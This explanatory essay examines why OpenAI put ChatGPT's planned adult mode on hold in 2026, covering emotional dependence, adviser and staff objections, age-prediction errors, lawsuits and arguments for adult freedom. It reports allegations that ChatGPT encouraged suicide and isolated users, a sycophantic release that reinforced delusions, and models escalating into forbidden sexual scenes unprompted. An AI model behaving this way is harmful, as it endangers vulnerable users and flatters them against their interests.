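# Emotional dependence as a reason for halting ChatGPT's adult mode

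## What adult mode was and how it was halted

In March 2026 OpenAI put on hold a planned ChatGPT setting that would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with the chatbot. Journalists mostly call the setting adult mode, and OpenAI reportedly called it "Citron mode" internally. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachments affect people before deciding about the product, according to the Agence France-Presse story in Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It gave no date for the setting's return.

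One fear behind the halt was that explicit chats would make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they would need its emotional support so badly that the rest of their lives suffered. Other worries included minors getting past the age checks and distraction from OpenAI's main products. OpenAI's public explanation centered on a concern very close to emotional dependence, while conceding that the evidence was missing.

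### What the feature would have allowed

Adult mode was planned as a text-only feature and never launched. ChatGPT would have joined in lewd conversations but would not have produced explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI spokesperson described what the feature would write as smut rather than pornography.

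Only adults were to have access to adult mode. OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that it was building a system to estimate whether users are under 18 from their behaviour in ChatGPT. If the system was not confident about a user's age, ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version. Adults placed in that version by mistake could prove their age to unlock the adult features.

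Press accounts switch between "erotica" and "erotic chat", which are not quite the same. A user who asks for an erotic short story gets a text to read, whereas in an erotic chat the chatbot can play the lover, answer in the first person and continue for as long as the user likes. The worry about dependence applies mainly to erotic chat, although adult mode would presumably have permitted both.

### From announcement to halt

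Before OpenAI announced adult mode, many users and developers had asked for what the company calls a "grown-up mode". They did so after the May 2024 release of the first Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed the document's rules on sexual and violent content and, according to Nolan, presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

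On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside advisers from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They were to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interaction with AI, but they had no veto. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, under the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The Ars Technica text reposted in Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* calls the timing curious, which seems fair.

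Altman also said in the October post that the company had been careful because of concerns about unhealthy attachment to AI, but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". When the post drew criticism, he replied that it had blown up "on the erotica point much more than I thought", and that erotica was only one example of greater freedom for adults. Five months after the post, the company said that it did not know enough to decide. The public record does not explain why its position changed.

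OpenAI originally planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. It missed that date and then hoped to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to NDTV's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In January 2026 the company briefed the Expert Council on its progress. The members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing emotional dependence and the likelihood that minors would gain access. The Decoder's article describes a council vote against the feature, while Engadget's describes a unanimous warning, so it is unclear whether the council held a formal vote.

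OpenAI kept working on the feature after that meeting. At the start of March it announced another delay, this time to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". That wording doesn't mention dependence or any other safety concern. In mid-March, when the Wall Street Journal published its account of the January meeting, OpenAI was still describing adult mode as an upcoming release.

Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) dates that report to Wednesday 25 March, while Sriram, writing for Reuters, dates it to Thursday 26 March, possibly because of time zones. OpenAI confirmed the decision to the newspaper. When Agence France-Presse asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add".

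OpenAI's spokesperson told the Financial Times that the erotic model was "on hold", as Business Today (2026) reported, while headlines used the stronger words "drops", "buries" and "shelves". The company promised research before any product decision, which implies that it still has a decision to make. It has therefore postponed judgement on whether explicit chats are harmful.

### How much of this is on the record

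Most of what outsiders know about the internal debate comes from unnamed sources in two newspapers, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. The heise online article *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* notes that the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters attributes the same report to "people familiar with the matter". Dozens of outlets carried the story, but they largely repeated those two newspapers, so their coverage adds little confirmation.

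Altman's promise and the creation of the Expert Council were public, and OpenAI supplied the wording about the March delay, the text-only limit, the "on hold" status and the wish for research. Only second-hand accounts describe what the advisers told the company in January, how many employees objected and how strongly, what investors said, and how much any of it influenced the people who made the decision. This does not make the reports doubtful, since the two newspapers had separate stories, OpenAI confirmed the central fact, and the objections attributed to the advisers are what one would expect from specialists in mental health and child development. But people who leak usually have a side in the argument, so an account based on their recollections may overstate or understate the influence of the worry about dependence.

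OpenAI spoke of studying "emotional attachments", which does not mean it agreed that its product causes dependence. The warning about unhealthy dependence comes from the reports about the council, the staff and the investors.

### What ChatGPT may write for adults now

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in Brazil on 6 September, reported that OpenAI had neither set a launch date for adult mode nor cancelled the idea. ChatGPT would discuss sex education, relationships and sexual health but could still refuse requests for explicit material.

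The written rule behind those refusals is more permissive than a flat ban. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, less than two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI (2025) placed sexual material in two classes:

- Sexual content involving minors is prohibited in every circumstance, including fiction and including edits to a text that the user supplies. Non-graphic discussion for education, or in someone's account of abuse, remains possible.
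- Erotica counts as "sensitive" content. ChatGPT should not write it except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate.

An example in the document shows how broadly OpenAI meant the word "artistic". A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The approved answer declines to be explicit but still tells the story, keeping the tension and omitting graphic detail. An answer that continues into explicit detail is marked as a violation. As an exception, the model may translate a novelist's own explicit scene or correct its grammar, as long as it adds no new explicit material. In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to let users generate erotica in age-appropriate settings while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Adult mode would have been the ChatGPT part of that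 plan.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the change as a reorganisation around five values, such as minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged. None of the sixteen headings in his comparison concerns sexual content, which is weak evidence that the update did not introduce adult mode without announcing it.

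A rule in the Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the company concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Some users will get more explicit text than the rule allows, and others will be refused answers that it permits.

OpenAI has made its rules stricter for teenagers. Its separate principles for users under 18 include a commitment to encourage offline relationships. On 18 August 2026 it launched a teen version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. According to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), this version tightens the limits on explicit sexual content and may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan reads the launch as an admission that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to.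 The launch can also be read less critically, since societies routinely restrict for children what they allow for adults. Still, the ban on professed feelings shows that OpenAI can control how the chatbot expresses emotion separately from its sexual content, and it could in principle do the same in an adult mode.

### Attachment, dependence and AI companions

A user who is attached to a chatbot feels a bond with it, enjoys its company, looks forward to talking to it and would be sorry to lose it. Many people are attached to a pet, a radio presenter or a long-running series in this way, and no one thinks they need help. Emotional dependence is a strong need for the chatbot's emotional support that is hard to go without and harms the rest of the user's life. A widower who chats with ChatGPT every evening and would miss it is attached. He is dependent if he can no longer get through a bad night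 without it and has stopped returning his daughter's calls because the chatbot is easier company.

The distinction between attachment and dependence is hard to apply because the outward signs overlap. Long hours of use could mean either, or neither, and both attached and dependent users would be expected to feel sad when a chatbot disappears. OpenAI's own vocabulary does not separate the two cleanly. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for "emotional reliance", the company's term for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or unhealthy attachment to it. Under that definition attachment is a problem only when it is unhealthy, so somebody has to judge which attachments are unhealthy.

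An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.ai are marketed as companions, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a companion mode whose characters include Ani, a highly sexualised anime figure. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people use it for these purposes, so for them it is also a companion.

In 2025, OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, and users protested that they had lost friendships and romantic relationships. Almost six thousand people signed one petition to keep the old model, which OpenAI eventually restored. Six thousand is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some signatories may not have been in love with the model. The episode shows that some people form such bonds with a general assistant, but not how common these bonds are or how many amount to dependence.

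Unlike most people who download companion apps, most ChatGPT users did not come looking for a companion, but many already confide in it about their relationships and troubles. Adult mode would have added explicit chat to ChatGPT, where it could have become part of a relationship that a user already had with the chatbot.

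## The case against launch made by advisers and staff

OpenAI's advisers and some of its staff worried about adding explicit chat to a chatbot that people already confide in. Their argument is roughly that some people who grew close to ChatGPT have died by suicide, and OpenAI has not shown that it has solved the problem. Sexual conversation would probably deepen such bonds, and ChatGPT would offer it to an enormous number of people at once. They conclude that OpenAI should wait, because a needless delay would deprive some adults of a kind of entertainment that smaller companies already sell, whereas if the fear proves right after a launch, people will lose friendships, marriages and possibly their lives.

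Nobody published the argument in quite this form. The Expert Council gave its advice in private, and most of the employees stayed anonymous. Only Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, set out his reasons at length under his own name. Because the argument is precautionary, its holders need to show a decent chance that explicit chats cause emotional dependence, not prove that they do. They also need some reason to think that adult mode would be worse than the existing ChatGPT.

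### The Expert Council's warning

The eight original members mostly study how technology affects mental health or child development. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists among them David Mohr of Northwestern University, who works on treating depression and anxiety with technology, and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six names, omitting Przybylski and Sara Johansen of Stanford. Its page gives no reason for the change, which is not in itself evidence of a protest.

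In January 2026, the council's members unanimously objected to the launch on two separate grounds, emotional dependence and access by minors. Perfect age checks would not help an adult who had become dependent, and a product might be unsuitable for children even if it were harmless to adults. A member could therefore have opposed the launch because of minors alone, although Engadget describes the council as unanimous on both points.

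OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns, according to The Decoder. This makes it hard to believe da Costa's claim, in *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*, that the rebuke "blindsided" executives. His report that the members were angry is easier to believe. Altman had announced the feature within hours of the council's public introduction and without warning his own staff, so the advisers were commenting on a promise he had already made publicly.

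Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, a member of the council, has suggested that a bond with a machine can be better than having none (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*). Someone with that view might still oppose adult mode because she thinks that a friendly chatbot helps a lonely person but a sexual one would make it harder to go back to people. She could not, however, make the simplest objection, that all attachment to a chatbot is bad and more of it is worse.

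### The deaths behind the "sexy suicide coach"

One council member told OpenAI that it risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The term "suicide coach" was already in use. Belanger reported in October 2025 that a lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach", and the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) used the same words when it helped to file seven more suits on 6 November.

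The member was thinking of ChatGPT users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. The press accounts do not identify them, but several cases were public by then:

- Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, his family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT built up a relationship with him and pulled him away from the people he relied on in real life.
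- Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2025. His mother's lawyers allege that ChatGPT went from being a resource to a friend and confidant, then an unlicensed therapist and finally a "frighteningly effective suicide coach", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. She filed her suit on 12 January 2026, the month in which the council met.
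- A 35-year-old man died after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona that he had called his "beloved". This is Adler's account of the case.

The first two descriptions come from one side in a lawsuit, and people who kill themselves usually have more than one reason. But they give a quite specific account of how closeness might become dangerous. The user starts by using the chatbot as a tool, then begins to confide in it and comes to feel that it understands him better than anyone else does. In a crisis he turns to the chatbot, which may go along with his despair, whereas a friend would have been alarmed and called someone. In the third case, the danger came instead from losing the chatbot.

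The council member presumably feared that sex would speed up the middle of this process by turning a confidant into a lover. The cases only partly support this. Raine's lawyers attribute his bond to a chatbot that "tirelessly positioned itself as uniquely understanding", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387* describes Gordon's chats as "emotionally intimate". This kind of closeness can develop without erotica. Da Costa mentions a closer match, a 14-year-old who died after an explicit romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.ai. But he was a child using another company's product, and his death is at least as much a reason to keep minors out.

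The deaths are a reason to take attachment to ChatGPT seriously, but they are an equally good reason to worry about the ordinary chatbot, which OpenAI did not withdraw.

### From explicit chat to harm, step by step

Employees warned of compulsive use, a tendency toward increasingly extreme content, and displacement of real-world social and romantic relationships, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. The summary lists these risks separately, but they are more persuasive as a chain in which explicit chats become compulsive, the content escalates, the chatbot crowds out other people, and the user ends up depending on it, though each step rests on an assumption.

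Use of explicit chats is compulsive when people keep returning even though they would rather stop. Frequent use alone is not enough, because people do many things often and happily. There is good reason to expect some compulsion, because the chatbot is available at any hour, keeps responding for as long as the user wants and adapts each scene to the person. However, some users may already have been spending those hours on pornography or another company's AI companion. Moving a bad habit to ChatGPT would leave them no better off, but adult mode would not have created the compulsion.

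The drift to more extreme content could happen because a user gets bored and asks for more, or because the model escalates by itself. Da Costa writes that OpenAI had seen its systems turn neutral premises into problematic scenes without prompting. If so, telling users to show restraint would not be enough.

Escalation toward more extreme material is nonetheless the weakest step in the argument. Violent or degrading material may be objectionable for reasons unrelated to dependence, and a person can develop extreme tastes and still be able to stop using the chatbot. Escalation contributes to dependence only if users come to want something that no partner would willingly provide, so that the chatbot becomes their only source of it. That may well happen to some people. The argument could also work without this step, since milder explicit chats might displace a partner just as effectively.

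Displacement requires that the hours spent with a chatbot come out of time with other people. They might instead come out of television, sleep or work, which could be harmful in other ways but would not isolate anyone. Displacement also requires that the user had relationships to neglect, or would have formed some. De Choudhury's point matters here because a person who has nobody and has stopped looking may have little to displace. Lonely people also have more reason to seek out a chatbot, so a finding that heavy users are isolated would not establish whether the isolation or the heavy use came first.

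The deaths illustrate the final link, from displacement to dependence and harm. With fewer people around, the user brings more of his troubles to the chatbot and finds it harder to do without. This dependence is harmful if the chatbot handles a crisis worse than the neglected friends would have, or if the company changes or removes the chatbot. It may also feed back into the first link, since a lonelier user has more reason to start another explicit chat.

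The employees could be right to object even if very few users became dependent, because ChatGPT has so many users. Their argument runs from compulsive use to withdrawal from other people and then to dependence, and the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. Suppose, with invented figures, that adult mode had 10 million users, that a tenth of them used it compulsively, that a tenth of those withdrew from other people, and that a tenth of those became dependent. Only one user in a thousand would become dependent this way, but that would still be 10,000 people.

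### Doubts about the mission

Some employees also asked what an erotic chatbot had to do with OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial intelligence benefits humanity. The Next Web describes staff who struggled to square that mission with the engineering effort needed to make a chatbot have sexual conversations without breaking the law. One complaint is that the feature would harm people, which depends on the chain of argument above. The other is that building it was an unworthy use of talent even if it harmed nobody, so a finding that explicit chats are safe would not answer it.

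The best-known statement from staff came from a former senior employee, who told the Financial Times: "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." This can be read as a prediction that chatbots will displace human relationships, or as a view about how people ought to live. On the second reading, a user who is happy with a chatbot as a spouse is still missing something important, and many people would agree. But the remark does not mention sex, and it applies equally to someone who spends every evening telling ChatGPT about his day.

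Claims about this employee's departure have grown as outlets repeated them. Business Today reports that the issue "contributed to" the departure, while Engadget says the employee left over the issue. One later account refers to "staff resignations" and calls adult mode a primary reason for the former employee's exit. The accounts closest to the Financial Times support one departure in which adult mode played some part. Other people may have left for the same reason, but the later account is not evidence that they did.

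### Adler's account of 2021

OpenAI had faced this question before. In the spring of 2021, Adler's team found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game, which used OpenAI's models, was producing a great deal of sexual fantasy, some of it involving children or violent abduction. Both the players and the AI initiated sexual content. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of the players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate about user freedom, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

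Adler told this story in a late October 2025 essay for the New York Times, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. His explanation of the ban is close to the council's later warning. He wrote that the problem was how intensely users became attached to chatbots, not erotica itself. In his account, erotica had to wait because volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people already struggling with their mental health, and OpenAI had no tools for managing such use safely.

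Adler's firsthand account is valuable and shows that the worry about attachment predates the lawsuits, but it is weak evidence about dependence. The 30 percent figure measures the amount of sexual chat, not how attached players were, and Adler doesn't say how many players came to harm. The episode also involved sexual stories about children, which would have forced OpenAI to act even if no player had become attached to the chatbot. Adler was writing four years later, when attachment to chatbots was constantly in the news, and he may remember the worry about attachment as more decisive than it was.

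The essay's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems, and Adler asked the company to prove it. He distrusted the claim because OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. Adler said such a test would cost less than 10 dollars in computing power.

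Adler proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. OpenAI had just released figures on how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis. Adler objected that it had left out earlier figures, so nobody could tell whether the numbers had improved.

The same release, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), did include a before-and-after comparison. It reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of responses falling short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. But that comparison measures the chatbot's answers, and Adler was asking about the users. A desperate person could get much better responses from ChatGPT and still talk to no one else.

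Adler would apparently accept erotica once OpenAI had shown that it could manage the risks, so his position is easier for the company to satisfy than an outright objection to sexual chatbots. OpenAI conceded much of his case five months later, when it halted adult mode for lack of "empirical evidence". The research it promised would meet his demand only if it published the results.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

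Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Wall Street Journal text in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

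According to Da Costa, Beiermeister objected that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were inadequate and that the feature could harm users. Da Costa does not specify the harms, so it is unclear whether Beiermeister shared the council's worry about dependence.

Da Costa suspects "strategic housecleaning", but the timing cannot establish that. Companies sometimes fire a critic for an unrelated reason and sometimes use a complaint as a pretext, and the two look identical from the outside. Telling them apart would require seeing the colleague's complaint, what OpenAI found when it investigated, and how the company had treated similar complaints about people who favoured adult mode. The press accounts provide none of this, only two contradictory statements.

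Her dismissal is also not evidence of whether explicit chats make people dependent, but it might have affected how many employees were willing to say that they do. If staff believed, rightly or wrongly, that she was fired for opposing the feature, some of them will have kept quiet, and the objections reported in newspapers would understate the opposition.

### What explicit chat would have to add

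The advisers and employees assumed that explicit chat adds to the dependence that ordinary chat creates, and the dependence argument against adult mode requires this to be true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three in every thousand of the people who would use adult mode would become dependent on ChatGPT without it. If the number is still three when they have explicit chats, dependence is still a problem, but halting adult mode protects nobody from it. If the number rises to nine, the council was right, and the launch makes six more people in every thousand dependent.

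Adult mode could make more users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Sex is one way people bond, and a chatbot that plays a lover encourages users to treat it as one. Users may also hide explicit chats from their partners, which would cut them off from the people most likely to notice a problem. But someone who uses a chatbot for arousal and then closes the window may be less attached to it than someone who has told it about his divorce every night for a year.

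The council members' judgement deserves weight because they knew far more about emotional dependence than the executives they were advising. But no adviser or employee in the published accounts compares people who have explicit chats with similar people who have only ordinary ones.

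## What investors objected to, and the other reasons for the halt

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. An investor who expected the launch to be badly received and earn little could object without having any opinion on whether explicit chats make people dependent.

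Altman seems to have disagreed with the investors about the money. He suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Neither side's estimates are public, but the investors' view is easy to understand given OpenAI's size. The company had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, CNBC reported. A hypothetical million new subscribers at $20 a month would have added $240 million a year, less than 2 percent of that revenue. OpenAI would have lost the whole gain if adult mode had driven away 2 percent of its existing business.

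The American investor Mark Cuban had made a similar argument in October 2025. He told Altman on X that the plan would "backfire. Hard", because parents would not trust the age checks and would push their children towards other chatbots (Fortune, 2025). On this view, even a perfect age check would not protect OpenAI if parents did not trust it.

Engadget also connects the concern of OpenAI's investors with the recent controversy over Grok, which had generated fake nude images of real people, including children. Adult mode would have produced only text, so it could not have caused exactly the same scandal, but OpenAI was trying to win business customers and might not have wanted to explain the difference.

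### Whether investors objected to dependence itself

The press accounts differ on what investors objected to, although they summarise the same Financial Times article. Business Today writes that employees and investors were concerned about broader risks to society, including unhealthy emotional dependence. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) also includes dependence in a single list of worries for both groups.

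Other outlets attribute different objections to different groups. In the Agence France-Presse story, employees ask about the company's mission and investors ask about its reputation. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) describes unhealthy attachment as an internal concern, and the only investor objection it reports is that the returns did not justify the risk. The Ars Technica extracts in Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT* attribute the warning about attachment to advisers and, again, only the concern about reputation to investors.

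The claim that investors feared dependence most likely arose because some writers merged two separate statements. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times as writing that the chatbot "faced growing pushback over how it could encourage unhealthy attachments to AI systems", a sentence that does not identify who objected. Sriram's summary for Reuters names employees and investors, but describes their concern as the effect of sexualised AI content on society, which may or may not include dependence.

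The only specific complaint the reports attribute to investors alone is about risk and return, so the safer reading is that they objected to how adult mode might hurt the company. Some may also have cared about the users.

An investor who fears dependence would want to see a study of users before changing their mind, whereas one who fears for OpenAI's reputation might be satisfied by calmer headlines or a bigger market, even if the studies came out badly. The investors' opposition is therefore not further evidence that explicit chats cause dependence. But it shows one way dependence could matter to a company that was indifferent to it, because stories about lonely users who fell in love with ChatGPT and came to harm would be bad for business.

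### Age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder reports that the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate held across all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults.

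Twelve million is probably well above the number of children who would have had explicit chats. Many of the misclassified teenagers would not have gone looking for erotica. The words "at times" also suggest that the system did better at other times, although Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the 12 percent without that qualification. OpenAI seems to have planned another barrier too, since The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the ChatGPT app's code referred to age verification for the feature. If every user had to prove their age, a wrong guess by the prediction system would not have been enough to let a child in. Still, if only one in twelve of the 12 million had explicit chats, that would be a million children.

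The Financial Times gave an error rate of over 10 percent, which may measure something slightly different from the 12 percent figure. The 12 percent covers only minors mistaken for adults. Newser describes the Financial Times figure as how often the system misclassifies users, which could include adults mistaken for minors.

The system also mistook adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and resented having to give up private information to get out. OpenAI can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but at its scale both affect many people. CNBC put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If 100 million of them were minors, misjudging another 1% of adults would affect 8 million more people.

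OpenAI replied that its error rate was in line with industry standards and that it was working on the system's accuracy. The error rate may well be typical, but that only means other companies make similar mistakes. A rate that is tolerable for a filter on violent film plots can be far too high for one that keeps children out of sexual role-play. OpenAI still had to identify minors in August 2026, when *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) described the new teen version as going to every under-18 user the company could detect.

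### Retraining the models

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make them write it reliably. The Next Web reports that when the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Business Today attributes the difficulty to the datasets, from which the engineers had to remove illegal or harmful material. The two accounts are compatible, since a model tends to reproduce the kinds of text it was trained on.

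The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual sex or child sexual abuse. A forbidden scene may differ from a permitted one only in a character's age or consent, and a user can introduce that detail a hundred messages into an otherwise acceptable conversation.

These difficulties would have delayed adult mode even if everyone at OpenAI had been certain that explicit chats were harmless.

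### Lawsuits as a business risk

In the week of the halt, CNBC described a document that OpenAI had given to prospective investors in its latest funding round. In it, OpenAI disclosed at least 14 lawsuits in California courts by ChatGPT users or their relatives, who blamed the company's products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". The company wrote that it was reviewing the cases in light of its safeguards and "the complex nature of the causes of mental illness".

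The Next Web counts at least eight suits over deaths and writes that OpenAI had flagged them among the top risks to its business. They look less prominent in CNBC's description, where they appear in a long list of risks that also includes OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, a conflict over Taiwan that could interrupt its supply of chips, roughly $665 billion in planned spending on computing, and several disputes with Elon Musk. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves if investors later claim they weren't warned, so the list is not evidence that OpenAI halted adult mode because of the lawsuits.

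The families' lawsuits did, however, make emotional dependence a financial risk for OpenAI. Some of the families allege that closeness to ChatGPT contributed to a death. If OpenAI had launched explicit chats after its advisers unanimously warned against them, lawyers in any later case could have used the warning to argue that the company knew the danger. No published account describes anyone at OpenAI making this point, but its lawyers very likely saw it.

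Legal pressure on OpenAI has grown since. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that in June 2026, days after the company filed for a stock market listing, several states subpoenaed it in an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users.

### The closure of Sora and other side projects

OpenAI was also trying to narrow its focus. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to a Wall Street Journal report of 16 March cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Simo wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. Arámburo's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) reports that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which areas to cut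 back and expected to tell staff within weeks.

On Tuesday 24 March, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the closure ended a partnership in which Disney was to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. News that OpenAI had shelved adult mode came within two days. According to Engadget, OpenAI linked the two decisions, saying it wanted to drop side projects such as Sora and the erotic chatbot and focus on tools such as coding assistants.

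The comparison with Sora is limited because adult mode would have produced text, which is much cheaper to generate than video. Forbes estimated that OpenAI spent $15 million a day on making users' videos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). At that rate, Sora would cost about $5.5 billion a year, roughly two fifths of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Stopping adult mode mainly saved engineers' and managers' time and avoided whatever trouble the launch would have caused.

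### Was dependence a cover for a commercial decision?

Futurism presents the halt as a decision by a company under pressure from competitors and struggling to make money. A more cynical version of that view is that OpenAI dropped adult mode for business reasons, then talked about emotional attachment because it sounded more responsible. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the timing, close to Sora's closure, as a sign that the halt was more than another change of product strategy, and argues that what makes AI appealing also makes it impossible to keep entirely safe.

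The timing supports the cynics. OpenAI heard the council's warning in January but was still promising in mid-March to launch the feature. It halted the feature only after Simo had told staff to give up side quests, and in the same week that it closed Sora. Nobody has pointed to a new finding about dependence from those weeks that could explain the change. OpenAI cited a lack of evidence in March, but that lack was just as much a problem in October, when Altman announced the feature.

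But OpenAI did not need a cover story. It said it ended Sora to simplify its products, and it could have said the same about adult mode. It had already given a similar explanation for the delay at the start of March, although The Decoder reports that it also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges then. If anything, mentioning emotional attachment was awkward for a company facing lawsuits over users' bonds with the ordinary chatbot.

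The worry also predated the change of strategy. The council raised it two months before Simo's speech, and Adler says his team had it in 2021. OpenAI did not invent the worry in March, though it may have brought it up then because it was convenient.

Contrary to the cynical view, a decision can be both commercial and about users' welfare. The investors' complaint was about OpenAI's reputation, and the prospect of harm to users was part of what threatened it. Even an executive who cared only about money would have had some reason to listen to the council.

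OpenAI would probably not have launched adult mode that spring even if nobody had raised dependence, because its models wrote forbidden scenes, its age system let many minors through, its investors were uneasy and it had a new policy of cutting side projects. If dependence had been the only objection, the company might well have gone ahead. Its advisers had unanimously warned it in January about both dependence and the danger to minors, and it had not stopped then.

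Dependence was therefore probably a contributing cause, but the public record does not show that it was the main one. Someone who saw the internal discussions might rank it higher, for example if the newspaper reports about the council's warning in mid-March alarmed the investors. Dependence may matter more to whether adult mode returns than it did to the halt. OpenAI can improve its age checks, retrain its models and resume the project when it has money and staff to spare, but none of that would show how explicit chats affect the adults who have them.

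## The case for letting adults have explicit chats

Adults are allowed to read erotic novels and watch pornography without first showing that it does them no harm. Supporters of adult mode see no reason to treat a chatbot differently, and they think the lack of evidence on dependence counts against a ban.

### Adults' freedom to choose

In his October post, Altman conceded that OpenAI's caution had made ChatGPT less useful and less fun for the many people whose mental health was fine, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). When critics objected to the erotica plan, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, which society keeps from children but not from adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025) that Altman also called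 the freedom to use AI as one wants "an important part of our mission". This partly answers the employees who asked what erotica had to do with the mission.

The principle predates Altman's post. In May 2024 Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, told NPR that OpenAI wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they didn't break the law or violate anyone's rights, according to Michigan Public (2024).

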